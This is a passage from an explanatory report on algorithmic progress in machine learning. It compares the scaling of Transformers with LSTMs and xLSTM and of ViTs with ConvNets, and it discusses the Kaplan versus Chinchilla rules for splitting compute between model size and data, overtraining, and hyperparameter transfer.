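LSTM: excess loss = 39.7·C^(-0.067)

The gap between the curves widens as the target gets harder:

| Point of comparison | Compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer |
|---|---|
| Excess loss of 3.4 | 7.9× |
| Excess loss of 2.5 | 29× |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77× |

Gundlach and colleagues also trained an early-style Transformer without four later refinements. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, so the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for about 85% of the difference in slope, and the refinements accounted for the rest.

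With these exponents, the gain measured from an LSTM run grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in compute. With the exponents for speech, it grows by a factor of 1.4. The two text curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the smallest runs in the fit, so the Transformer was ahead throughout the measured range.

The largest runs were small, using about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the Transformer and 10^17 for the LSTM, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach an excess loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest run used. The 29× figure therefore probably depends on some extrapolation, and the 77× figure depends on much more. Sanderson and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP, and the fitted curves give 49 times for an LSTM run of that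 size.

### How much the third decimal matters

Rounding alone noticeably changes these gains. The published coefficients and exponents give gains of 6.8 and 25 at the two loss levels, instead of the reported 7.9 and 29. The LSTM's exponent has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001. The next table shows how changing the exponent by that amount affects the gain for LSTM runs of two sizes. The first pair of columns keeps the coefficient fixed at 39.7, while the second pair keeps the predicted loss at 10^17 FLOP fixed instead.

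| LSTM exponent | 10^19 FLOP, same coefficient | 10^22 FLOP, same coefficient | 10^19 FLOP, same loss at 10^17 | 10^22 FLOP, same loss at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 79× | 580× | 52× | 380× |
| 0.067 | 49× | 340× | 49× | 340× |
| 0.068 | 31× | 200× | 47× | 300× |

With the coefficient fixed, a change in the third decimal raises or lowers the gain at 10^19 FLOP by more than a third. Holding the coefficient fixed exaggerates the uncertainty, because the change then also alters the predicted loss at sizes where the researchers measured it. If the curve must still match the loss at 10^17 FLOP, the gain changes by only about 5% at 10^19 and 13% at 10^22.

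The confidence interval reflects only the scatter of points around the fitted line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from their training settings, the assumed floor and the choice of data. To allow for these, they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, or 0.0065, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all the historical improvements they considered, 3,360×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The direction of the result does not change with errors of this size, but the multiplier at large scale is very uncertain.

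### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

The LSTMs had only one layer, while the Transformers became deeper as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues checked this choice by training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol's results also support using one layer at these sizes, since their best LSTMs had one layer for every 256 units of width and the widest LSTM in the MIT experiment had 384 units. But the same rule would give 16 layers at a width of 4,096. Extending the one-layer curve to much larger runs therefore assumes a design that developers would probably not use at that scale.

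Another problem with such small models is that the vocabulary takes up a large share of their parameters. Each model stored one vector for each of 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, these vectors account for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, which leaves 1.2 million for the LSTM layer itself. In the largest Transformer, they account for 12.9 million of 29 million. The models also use these vectors to score every possible next token, so most of the LSTM's arithmetic went into the vocabulary too. In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent layer would dominate, because its parameters grow with the square of the width. The slope could then be different, but it isn't clear in which direction.

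Sequence length could bias the comparison either way. Following earlier practice, the researchers sent the LSTM's error signal back through at most 32 tokens, which made longer connections harder to learn and may have made the LSTM look worse than it had to. But the sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the Transformer had little distant text to use. If its advantage comes mainly from distant text, the gap should be wider for the longer contexts that developers use in practice.

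The comparison also depends on how well each network was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each kind of network, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes in shortened runs. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. One change they made was to remove dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and this lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More such improvements may exist, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might give the LSTM a better exponent. Their Transformer exponent is close to the 0.092–0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer, but they found very little work on LSTM scaling with which to compare their LSTM exponent.

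Gundlach and colleagues name Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) among the studies that found little change in exponents between architectures or optimizers. Bansal and colleagues measured how quickly translation improves with more data, rather than with more compute. Two networks could improve equally fast with data even if one needed a much larger model to do so. Translating single sentences also involves short texts, where an LSTM is at little disadvantage. These differences may explain the disagreement, but they don't prove that the MIT result holds more generally.

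The speech and text experiments each trained both networks on the same data, and both found a steeper slope for the Transformer. This makes it fairly likely that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTMs of that period grows with scale, although neither experiment directly measured the gain at the size of modern training runs. Comparing exponents across separate studies would not settle the question. One well-known study of Transformers, which used different data and a different tokenizer, found an exponent of 0.154. The gap between that and the MIT figure of 0.093 is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM.

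### Do newer recurrent networks close the gap?

The LSTM's weaknesses may not apply to every network with a running memory. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) studied the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM that also has a fixed-size memory but can process a training text in parallel. They trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2, all with the same training recipe. The models had from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the training runs used from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the smallest run used more compute than any in the MIT experiment.

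xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute tested. The researchers who ran the comparison include Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and some work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. They compared only loss, not how well the models perform other tasks.

Most of the xLSTM's saving in compute appears to come from needing less arithmetic than a Transformer of the same size. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM and the best Transformer of a given size had about the same loss. But attention takes a large share of a Transformer's compute when texts are long, and most of the training runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, so a developer could train a larger xLSTM with the same compute. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) contains a similar warning about comparisons that use long contexts relative to model size. In its 757-million-parameter Transformer, attention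 added about 80% to the arithmetic that the parameters alone required.

This particular advantage should shrink as models grow, if the texts stay the same length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing each token with the others adds a fraction

n / (12·d)

to a Transformer's arithmetic, where n is the length of the context and d the width of the model. With 8,192 tokens, that is 67% at a width of 1,024 but only 8% at a width of 8,192. The exponents in the xLSTM study point the same way, at 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. Taken at face value, they mean that xLSTM's saving falls by about 14% for every tenfold increase in compute. The difference is too small to rely on, given how much a third decimal can matter, and longer contexts would favour xLSTM again. These exponents also come from fits without a loss floor, so they are not comparable with the MIT figures.

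The ratio between the exponents is more informative. The Transformer's exponent is about 39% larger than the LSTM's in the MIT experiment but only about 6% larger than xLSTM's, so recurrence itself does not seem to make a network's scaling curve much flatter. The growing gain over the LSTM reflects the recurrent networks available in 2017, and the Transformer would save no compute compared with xLSTM at long contexts.

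Other work has tried to speed up recurrent networks by computing their steps in parallel. State-space models such as Mamba make the new memory a linear function of the old one, which lets chips combine many updates in parallel, but Danieli and colleagues point out that this linearity limits what the network can express. Their technique, developed at Apple, keeps the update nonlinear. It treats all the steps of an LSTM as one system of equations, starts with a guess for every step and corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough for their networks. Each round takes about 10 successive steps for a text of 1,024 tokens, instead of 1,024.

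This technique does more arithmetic than the ordinary one but finishes up to 665 times sooner, so it would look worse if we counted only FLOP. Danieli and colleagues used it to train modified LSTMs with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as Transformers and Mamba models of similar size. This suggests that slow training had kept researchers from finding out what large LSTMs could do, although a match at one size does not show that LSTMs improve with compute at the same rate as Transformers.

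Developers can also combine the two approaches by using attention in some layers and a recurrent update that takes less compute in others. Beck and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of alternatives to the standard Transformer. Poli and colleagues found that such hybrids improved on Transformers, and Shen and colleagues found that models without full attention scaled about as well as Transformers.

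## Do vision models show the same pattern?

In 2020 a team at Google applied an almost unmodified Transformer to image recognition, where convolutional networks (ConvNets) had led for most of a decade. The resulting Vision Transformer (ViT) did worse than ConvNets after training on about a million images and better after training on hundreds of millions. This resembles the pattern in language, where the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But data, compute and training recipe often changed together in the vision comparisons, and studies that separate them show a less clear pattern.

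### What a ConvNet takes for granted

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, such as a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across an image and computes an output at every position. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the weights are the same at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases.

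A convolution is a special case of a general layer that connects every output to every pixel, as Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) explain in *Scaling MLPs*. For a black-and-white image of 224 × 224 pixels, a general layer with one output per pixel has about 2.5 billion weights. A 3 × 3 convolution sets nearly all of them to zero and reuses the same nine weights at every position. The network then has far fewer weights to learn, so it needs fewer examples if these constraints suit the images.

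A ViT cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 tokens. Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer. The network adds a list of numbers to each patch to mark its position, but Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that these numbers carry no information at first about which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn the layout of an image from data. After training, theirs gave neighbouring patches similar numbers, and some of the attention in its early layers covered only short distances, much like a convolution.

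### The crossover

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on datasets of three sizes (pre-training), trained them briefly on ImageNet (fine-tuning), and then measured their accuracy on ImageNet. In the model names, B and L stand for base and large, and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
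| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M (internal to Google) | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs scored a few points below similarly sized ResNets, the standard ConvNets of the time. When trained on the larger datasets, they scored higher. A ViT-L/16 reached 87.76% accuracy after 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, while the best ResNet took 9,900 core-days to reach 87.54%.

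The table does not isolate the effect of data. ViT-L/16 went through ImageNet 300 times and JFT-300M 14 times, so the JFT-300M run processed about 11 times as many images and used that much more compute. Still, extra compute alone would probably not have helped on ImageNet, where the large ViT did worse than the base one despite doing about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per image.

A second experiment used random subsets of JFT-300M. With 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that took about as much compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. A pair of larger networks showed the same reversal.

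### More data, more compute or a better recipe?

To isolate the effect of compute, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on the full JFT-300M, so that a shortage of images would not limit any of them. The ViTs outperformed the ResNets at every compute budget and needed two to four times less compute to reach the same average score on five tests. This saving is much smaller than the 15-fold saving in the headline comparison, where the training schedules also differed.

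The saving did not clearly grow with compute. One ResNet reached 80.7% on ImageNet with 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and a ViT matched it with 5.5 × 10^19, a 1.7-fold saving. The largest ResNet reached 87.2% with 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a ViT came within 0.1 points of that with 1.6 × 10^21, a saving of about 2-fold. For the other ResNets in this range, interpolating between the published results gives savings of 1.7- to 2.5-fold, with no steady trend. If the saving had grown at the rate found in the MIT experiment on LSTMs, it would have increased 2.7-fold over the same range.

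In this study, the gain from putting convolutional layers in front of a Transformer did depend on compute. One of these hybrids reached 84.9% with 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, and by the same interpolation a pure ViT would have needed about 2.7 times as much. At around 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hybrid and a ViT both scored 87.1%, so the convolutional layers no longer saved compute.

The crossover therefore seems to come mainly from data. But the subset experiment used the same settings for every subset, with no extra measures to stop the networks from memorising a small dataset, so it cannot show whether ViTs need more images or different training settings when images are scarce.

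*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) tested the recipe by training ViTs, which it calls DeiT, on ImageNet alone. It mainly added stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) and other safeguards against memorising. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists the base DeiT at 83.1% accuracy, 5 points above the original ViT-B/16 with the same images, model size and final resolution. Most of the ViT's shortfall on ImageNet therefore came from its training recipe. Some DeiT models also learned from the predictions of a trained network, and *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that this teacher was a ConvNet, which could have passed on some of its assumptions. Steiner and colleagues later found that careful augmentation and similar measures could generally substitute for about ten times as much training data, according to *A Survey on Cell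 Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024).

### Stronger ConvNets

The ConvNets in the 2020 comparison also had room to improve. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, retrained the widely used ResNet-50 with a recipe close to DeiT's, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Training took 300 passes through the images instead of 90, so part of the gain may come from using more than three times the compute.

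The researchers then kept the recipe fixed and borrowed design choices from Transformers one at a time, such as larger filters and fewer normalization layers, without adding attention. The resulting model, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% accuracy. Swin, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scored 81.3% using about the same amount of arithmetic per image. A version of ConvNeXt with the uniform layout of a plain ViT came within 0.2 points of ViT accuracy at each of three model sizes.

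With pre-training on 14 million images, ConvNeXt still did slightly better than Swin at matching sizes, and the largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8% accuracy. But in the 2020 results, ViTs overtook convolutional networks somewhere between 9 and 90 million images, so this experiment did not reach the range where ViTs had been clearly ahead.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, went much further. They argued that many earlier studies had compared ViTs with weak ConvNets, usually the original ResNet. They took NFNet, a ConvNet design from 2021, and pre-trained it on about 4 billion labelled images with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips. The loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest model performed about as well as the best published ViTs:

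| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training, TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | ConvNet | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | ViT | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | ViT | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | ViT | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network, and found no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs are superior. However, they took the ViT accuracies from other papers instead of retraining the models, and estimated the core-hours from training speed. Those papers used a different version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images. NFNet also suits TPU-v4 chips particularly well. On the older TPU-v3, they estimate that it would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, evidently a slip), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

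The accuracies are also too close together to reveal moderate differences in efficiency. ViT-G/14 used 2.3 times the compute of ViT-g/14 but gained only a quarter of a percentage point, so one kind of network could be twice as efficient as the other and the accuracies would hardly differ. An advantage that kept growing with compute would be easier to see.

*ViTamin* (2024) got a different result with a different training task. It trained several networks on the same large collection of images and captions to match each image to its text. ConvNeXt fell behind ViTs with 16-pixel patches, although it had beaten them on ImageNet. Moving from the base to the large size added 6.4 points for the ViT and 3.6 for ConvNeXt. This test is fairer than Smith's in one respect, because the networks shared a dataset and set-up. But in the standard versions of these networks, going from base to large multiplies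 the arithmetic per image by about 3.5 for a ViT and 2.2 for ConvNeXt, so compute could account for some of the difference in gains.

### Almost no assumptions about images

If scale could always replace built-in assumptions, a network with none should eventually match networks that have them. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every output to every input. An MLP has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect its performance.

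Trained on ImageNet alone, the best MLP reached 31.7% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for a small ResNet that was given the images at higher resolution. Pre-training on 12 million images raised the MLP's accuracy to 43.3%, and averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised it to 51.5%. On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten kinds of object, the pre-trained MLP scored 94.2%, slightly above the small ResNet without pre-training. More data made up for much of the MLP's handicap, but on ImageNet it never overtook the ConvNet. Bachmann and colleagues, who ran all their experiments on a single GPU, expected that overtaking it would take far more images and chips than they had.

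They also found that extra compute for MLPs should go mainly toward more data. With ten times the compute, the best allocation was about 4.5 times as many images and 2.2 times as many parameters, whereas Transformers do best when both grow about equally.

Augmentation mattered even more for MLPs than for ConvNets. An MLP pre-trained on 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while one trained with augmentation but no pre-training scored 75.4%. Randomly flipping and shifting images trains a network to recognize an object when it moves, an ability largely built into a ConvNet's design. Design, data and training recipe can therefore partly substitute for one another, so it is hard to attribute the crossover to only one of them.

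### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

ViTs no longer need very large datasets to match ConvNets on ImageNet. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) updated the plain ViT with refinements from language models and trained it on ImageNet alone. The base version scored 84.2%, compared with 83.8% for a ConvNeXt that does 14% less arithmetic per image.

ConvNets still beat ViTs on some more specialised images. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a ConvNet beat a ViT of nearly equal size by 11 points at detecting objects in one set of aerial images, and the gap narrowed on a larger dataset. The datasets differ in more than size, so this only weakly supports the idea that the amount of data explains the gap.

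Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, made a more controlled comparison with three-dimensional medical scans. In a pilot on about 630,000 scans, they gave each training method up to 400 GPU-hours. The ConvNet did best at locating structures within a scan, and the ViT did best at classifying whole scans. They then scaled up to 2.1 million scans and tried two sizes of each network. On these tasks, a larger ViT was substantially better, but a ConvNet with nearly seven times the parameters brought no consistent benefit. The final ViT took 12,500 GPU-hours and the final ConvNet took 500, so comparing them does not show which is more efficient at equal compute.

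ConvNets have also returned to image generation, where Transformers had become standard. *DiCo* (2025) found that attention in several leading image generators falls mostly on nearby patches, a pattern that convolution could handle. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced attention in an existing generator with a new kind of convolution and reported better images with less compute.

Built-in assumptions do not always lose value with scale. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and some networks have this symmetry built in. Those networks had better scaling exponents than networks that had to learn the symmetry, so their advantage grew with compute. The result may differ from vision because the symmetry holds exactly in physics, while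 a ConvNet's assumptions are only roughly true of photographs.

### ConvNets before and after AlexNet

ConvNets themselves existed long before there was enough data and compute to use them widely. Researchers were already training them in the 1980s, and Smith and colleagues date their first commercial use to the 1990s. Liu and colleagues write that for decades ConvNets were used mainly for narrow tasks such as recognising digits, faces and pedestrians, while most work on vision relied on hand-designed features. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on GPUs with more than a million ImageNet photographs. Its success in the ImageNet competition led the field to adopt ConvNets within a few years.

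This history fits the idea that a method can help little at one scale and a great deal at another, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because faster chips, a much larger dataset and new training techniques arrived together. The 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured doesn't show this either, since their baseline was AlexNet itself. Measuring the effect directly would require training ConvNets and the older feature-based systems on the same images at several levels of compute, starting from those of the 1990s.

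## How can a better split between model size and data be worth more at larger scale?

The Transformer overtook the LSTM because it is a different network, but a gain can also grow with compute when developers keep the same network and change only its size and how long they train it. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP for N parameters and D tokens, so a fixed compute budget allows either a larger model or more text. With 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train 40 billion parameters on about 40 billion tokens, or 5 billion parameters on about 330 billion. In 2022 a study overturned the standard advice on this choice, and in theory the correction is worth more in larger runs.

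### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into a larger model. In their rule, model size N grows as C^0.73 and training data D as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute should go to a model 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, they varied model size at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

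L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The three estimates of the exponent for N were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher:

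| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run. But it had a better optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. Both changes helped in small tests, so they may explain part of its advantage. A more controlled test used 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models with the same proportions. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by the new rule, reached a lower loss than the 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by Kaplan's.

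### Why Kaplan's rule was off

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the final layer | 0.71 |
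| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without the decay | 0.50 |

The final layer scores every word in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for large models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was about as long as the best training run or longer. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past warmup, which made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly as models got larger. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed this slow growth to the decay of the learning rate, but correcting the decay changed little.

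Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, emphasise how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (the vocabulary's stored vectors), and most of their models were small enough for this to matter. When Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula, removed those parameters and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

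Both explanations involve effects that fade as models grow, so a rule fitted to small runs gave the wrong split for large ones. But small runs were enough to find the right rule. Porian and colleagues used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP for tuning and one full scaling experiment, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. For Chinchilla's compute budget, their fit predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

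### The gain, step by step

Gundlach and colleagues calculate what this correction is worth. They assume that the Chinchilla formula is true, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and that a developer splits the budget by Kaplan's rule:

N = 3.6 × 10^-6 · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Substituting these into the formula gives

excess loss = 28,738·C^(-0.2482) + 20.3·C^(-0.0756)

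With the best split, reaching an excess loss of x takes 5.4 × 10^19 / x^6.51 FLOP. The gain is the developer's compute divided by that amount:

gain = 1.85 × 10^-20 · C · (28,738·C^(-0.2482) + 20.3·C^(-0.0756))^6.512

At 10^22 FLOP, the two terms in brackets are 0.100 and 0.442. The best split could reach their sum, 0.541, with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.4.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Best split by the formula | Gain, full expression | Gain, power-law approximation |
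|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.65 billion, 26 billion | 1.2× | 0.09× |
| 10^22 | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4× | 0.9× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18× | 9.5× |

The last column uses 6.13 × 10^-12 · C^0.508, a shortcut that Gundlach and colleagues suggest for runs of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above. It drops the model-size term because that term is small in large runs. But the full formula raises the sum to the power of 6.5, so even at 10^24 FLOP, where the term is only 9% of the excess loss, dropping it nearly halves the gain. The true gain cannot be below 1, since no split can beat the best one.

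The gain grows because Kaplan's rule gives large models too little text. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute uses only 1.9 times as much text, which cuts the data term by 16%, while the best split cuts the whole excess loss by 30%. Both developers use the same architecture, and the Chinchilla formula describes both of their models, so the new recipe's curve is steeper only because the old recipe wastes a larger share of the compute as the budget grows. Near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the two rules give the same model size and the gain is 1.

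If developers had only used the wrong fixed ratio of data to model size, the gain from correcting it would not grow with scale. For example, if they had always used 2 tokens per parameter instead of 20, they would have needed about 1.6 times the compute of the best split at 10^22 FLOP and 1.5 times at 10^24, using the corrected constants discussed below.

### How far to trust the 18×

The constants in this calculation come from the weakest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) rebuilt the data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the printed constants. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments. The corrected fit agrees with the other two estimates, so the rule of equal growth still holds.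 Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025) found that the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under three ways of counting the parameters.

The size of the gain is less robust. With the corrected constants, the gain is 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP, 2.2× at 10^22 and 7.8× at 10^24.

The gains also depend on how one reads Kaplan's rule. Kaplan and colleagues stated it in terms of the compute a run would need with very small batches (the text processed in each update), which is half of what the run uses at the batch size they recommend. Gundlach and colleagues put the whole budget into the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues appear to have halved the budget first, since they report that the rule advises 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP, whereas the whole budget would give 7.7 billion. Halving the budget and using the corrected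 constants reduces the gains to 1.0×, 1.4× and 3.9×.

That is close to an earlier estimate. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for models the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They compared the lowest loss each scaling law predicts for a given compute budget, instead of judging both splits by the Chinchilla formula.

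These figures at 10^24 FLOP are all extrapolations, since the largest fixed budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 3 × 10^21. The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one that mostly predicts losses more accurately. In one set of runs, its error on larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although the two were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions.

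### Did anyone follow the old rule?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used. Kaplan and colleagues noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than their rule called for. Under the version of the rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model with GPT-3's compute budget would have about 510 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 was about a third of that size and trained on three times as much text.

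Ho and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-3 and PaLM as close to Kaplan's advice. Both views have some basis, because Kaplan and colleagues' paper contains another formula, which estimates data use at the recommended batch size. For GPT-3's compute budget, it gives about 280 billion tokens, close to what GPT-3 used.

A more direct way to measure the waste is to put the splits that developers really used into the Chinchilla formula:

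| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Gain available from a better split, original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3× | 2.9× |

With the original constants, Kaplan's rule would have implied gains of 11× to 17× at these budgets. The actual waste was smaller, but it grew with model size because developers kept training on about 300 billion tokens as their models got larger. The gain from correcting the split therefore depended on scale in practice too, and was probably a factor of two or three for the largest models of the time.

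### Is correcting a mistake algorithmic progress?

A better split between model size and data counts as algorithmic progress by the usual definition, because developers after 2022 could use what researchers had learned to reach the same loss with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the split as part of the training algorithm, and it contributes a factor of 3.7 to their estimate of total progress up to 2023.

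But the size of this gain depends on how bad the earlier advice was. If Kaplan and colleagues had counted the final layer and shortened the warmup, much of the measured gain would never have existed, and language models today would be no worse. If the reference algorithm had used an even worse rule, the gain would be larger. Developers can also make this gain only once. The gain in the formula keeps rising with compute, but only relative to a rule that nobody would now use, so it is weak evidence that future methods will gain value as runs grow. The comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM is better evidence, because the LSTM was a leading method of its day.

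### Training past the Chinchilla point

Few developers follow the Chinchilla rule now either. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) lists the published figures for 257 base models. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models with fewer than a billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

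As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. The best split also depends on how much compute the model will use after training. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with about 20 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a little over half the training compute. But running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves around 25 billion FLOP per token. These savings offset its extra training compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular model can easily reach. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that small, long-trained models are even more attractive when users draw many answers to each question,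 because each additional answer takes less compute.

This choice makes methods look worse in estimates that count only training compute. Llama 2's recipe needed nearly twice the training compute of the best split, which appears as a loss of efficiency even if the recipe reduced the total compute for training and use.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They usually find good values by trying many, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as often prohibitively expensive for large models. A developer can repeat a run of 10^18 FLOP twenty times, but can't do the same with a run that uses most of its chips for months.

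Copying a small model's tuned settings to a larger model does not work well by default, because the best learning rate changes with the model's width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that in a standard network, the size of each update relative to the weights changes as layers get wider. In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues introduced maximal update parametrization (μP), which keeps this relative size steady by rescaling the initial weights and dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by their width. If a hidden-layer rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, then 0.001 should work at a width of 2,048.

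Later methods transfer more settings from small models to large ones. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) tunes the parts of a network separately in a model with 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion training tokens, then applies the results to a model with a billion parameters. If the larger model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, its run takes about 250 times the compute of a small one, so a hundred small trials use less than half the compute of one large run. *DistP* (2026) extends the idea to training in which groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. Its reference learning rate stayed close to the best one as models became up to 16 times deeper.

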